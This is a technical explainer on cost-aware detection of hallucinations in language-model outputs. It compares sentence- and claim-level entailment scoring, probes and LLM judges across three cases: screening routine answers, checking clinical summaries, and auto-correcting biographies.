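Suppose a company's model writes 10,000 routine answers a day, and the company wants a person to read the worst ones. A missed error does little harm, so a low cost per answer matters more than finding every mistake.

Sentences are a convenient unit because ordinary software can split an answer into them without a model call. With five samples, sentence-response scoring takes 5 calls and 25 comparisons per answer. Bouchard and colleagues recommend sentence-response entailment when scoring claims would take too much compute. It is a reasonable way to mark doubtful sentences but a bad way to rank whole answers, because its scores correlated poorly with accuracy in their tests.

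| Sentence score, averaged over the answer | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.25 to 0.50 | −0.06 to 0.19 |
| Non-contradiction | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.24 to 0.37 |

The screen should therefore rank answers by their mean non-contradiction probability and use entailment to mark sentences within them. Both measures come from the same 25 comparisons.

The lowest-ranked tenth of the answers can then go through claim-response scoring. This step reuses the samples, so it adds only one extraction call and 125 comparisons per answer. For all 10,000 answers, the two steps take 51,000 calls and 375,000 comparisons. Scoring claims in every answer would take 60,000 calls and 1.25 million comparisons. On a T4, the comparison time falls from about 28 hours to 8, but the number of calls falls by only 15%. Drawing three samples instead of five would save far more calls but would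 lose some accuracy.

The correlations come from tests with ten samples. The two-step arrangement and the choice of one tenth are judgment calls, and because the correlations are so low, many poor answers will pass. If all the answers resemble biographies, comparing complete answers by BERTScore ranks them better.

A company that runs its own open model could avoid sampling. *SpanUQ* (2026) uses a probe of the model's activations, which adds less than 50 milliseconds to the 2 to 5 seconds it takes to write an answer. Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as the answer itself. Preparing the probe's training data took about 40 hours of GPU time and $1,000 in calls to a labeling model, and training took another 5 to 9 hours per model, so the probe makes sense only for large volumes of answers.

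### A medical summary where one error matters

When a hospital uses a model to summarize a patient's record, a wrong dose in the summary could injure the patient. Unlike in the biography tests, the detector can use the source document, which here is the patient's record. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) counts a summary as faithful if the source document supports its facts. The hospital's main check should also be whether the record supports the summary's facts, with sampling as a supplement.

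The response should be split into claims that keep their qualifying details. If "the patient takes 5 mg of apixaban twice daily" is reduced to "the patient takes apixaban", the claim can pass even if the dose is wrong. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) splits summaries into propositions that keep these details and checks each against the patient's record. It compares numbers and units separately because two sentences with different doses can be very similar in meaning. It also checks the order and duration of events and looks for conditions that can't occur together.

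To score the claims, the program can use the record as the premise and each claim as the hypothesis. If the record fits into the entailment model's input, 25 claims need only 25 comparisons and no samples. A longer record has to be searched or divided first. Five sampled summaries would add 125 comparisons and could reveal claims that the model states inconsistently, but they are a weak safeguard on their own. *PROVE* (2026), which concerns questions about medical images, warns that consistency checks tend to reinforce an error when the model systematically misreads the evidence. It also mentions RadFlag, an earlier method that applies sampling to claims in radiology reports.

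Entailment is safer than non-contradiction for both comparisons, because an invented allergy may contradict nothing in the record or the samples.

Because a missed error can do serious harm, any useful threshold is very high. If missing an error is 50 times as bad as checking a claim, the rule from the section on thresholds gives 0.98. Averaged entailment scores rarely get that high. In CVS Health's *Long-Text Uncertainty Quantification*, another demonstration with Queen Suthida's biography, the highest score among 22 claims was 0.955, so a threshold of 0.98 would have flagged them all. A clinician can therefore use the scores to decide which claims to check first, but not to justify skipping the rest.

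The clinician can use the minimum score to choose which summaries to read first. This follows Bouchard and colleagues' advice for high-risk uses, which they didn't test. Giving priority to doses, allergies and diagnoses would improve the order further.

Replacing the clinician with a language-model judge would be risky. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* compared six models with radiologists at detecting hallucinations. The consistency scores were only 0.37 to 0.55, and the models missed hallucinations and reported ones that didn't exist.

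None of the scorers flags a fact that the summary leaves out. Finding a missing allergy requires a separate search of the patient's record. A graph's merged list might also help, because it includes facts that appear in the sampled responses but not in the original one. In the graph demonstration, the king's coronation was absent from the original biography but scored 0.78. The comparative study didn't test this use of the list. Its evidence for using claims and entailment comes from biographies and encyclopedic questions, so the hospital would need to test any of these choices on its own labeled summaries before relying on them.

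### A draft that a program corrects

Suppose a publisher wants short biographies with fewer errors and has no editor to check them. The program has to delete doubtful material itself, so it must split each biography into claims.

Claim-response entailment with five samples is the best-supported scorer for this purpose. In the comparative study, filtering by claim-response scores generally raised accuracy the most, and graph-based filtering was close. The whole process takes seven calls: five for samples, one for extraction and one for rewriting.

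CVS Health's second demonstration applies this process to biographies written by GPT-4o. In Queen Suthida's biography, the program deleted 13 of the 22 claims because they scored below 1/3. Across 20 biographies, the same threshold raised the share of supported claims from 67% to 77%. A publisher that wants 90% would have to use its own labeled biographies to choose a higher threshold, and would lose more true details.

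Rewriting also introduced a new problem in Queen Suthida's biography, which now ends with the claim that her military career and commitment to royal security ultimately led to her role as queen. The nine retained claims cover her service, rank and marriage, but include no causal connection between them. The rewriting model added that connection after scoring was complete.

A second check could catch such additions by extracting claims from the rewritten text and comparing them with the same five samples. If half of the 25 claims remain, this takes one more call and about 60 comparisons. If none of the samples make the connection, it should get a low score. This check is a suggestion and has not been tested as part of the method.

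A graph is worth its higher cost mainly if the publisher also wants to add facts. In the graph demonstration, the original answer had 14 claims and the merged list had 37. The program kept all 14 and added seven from the samples, so a third of the claims for the new version came from outside the original. Adding claims may improve a thin draft, but it doesn't suit an author who asked only for corrections.
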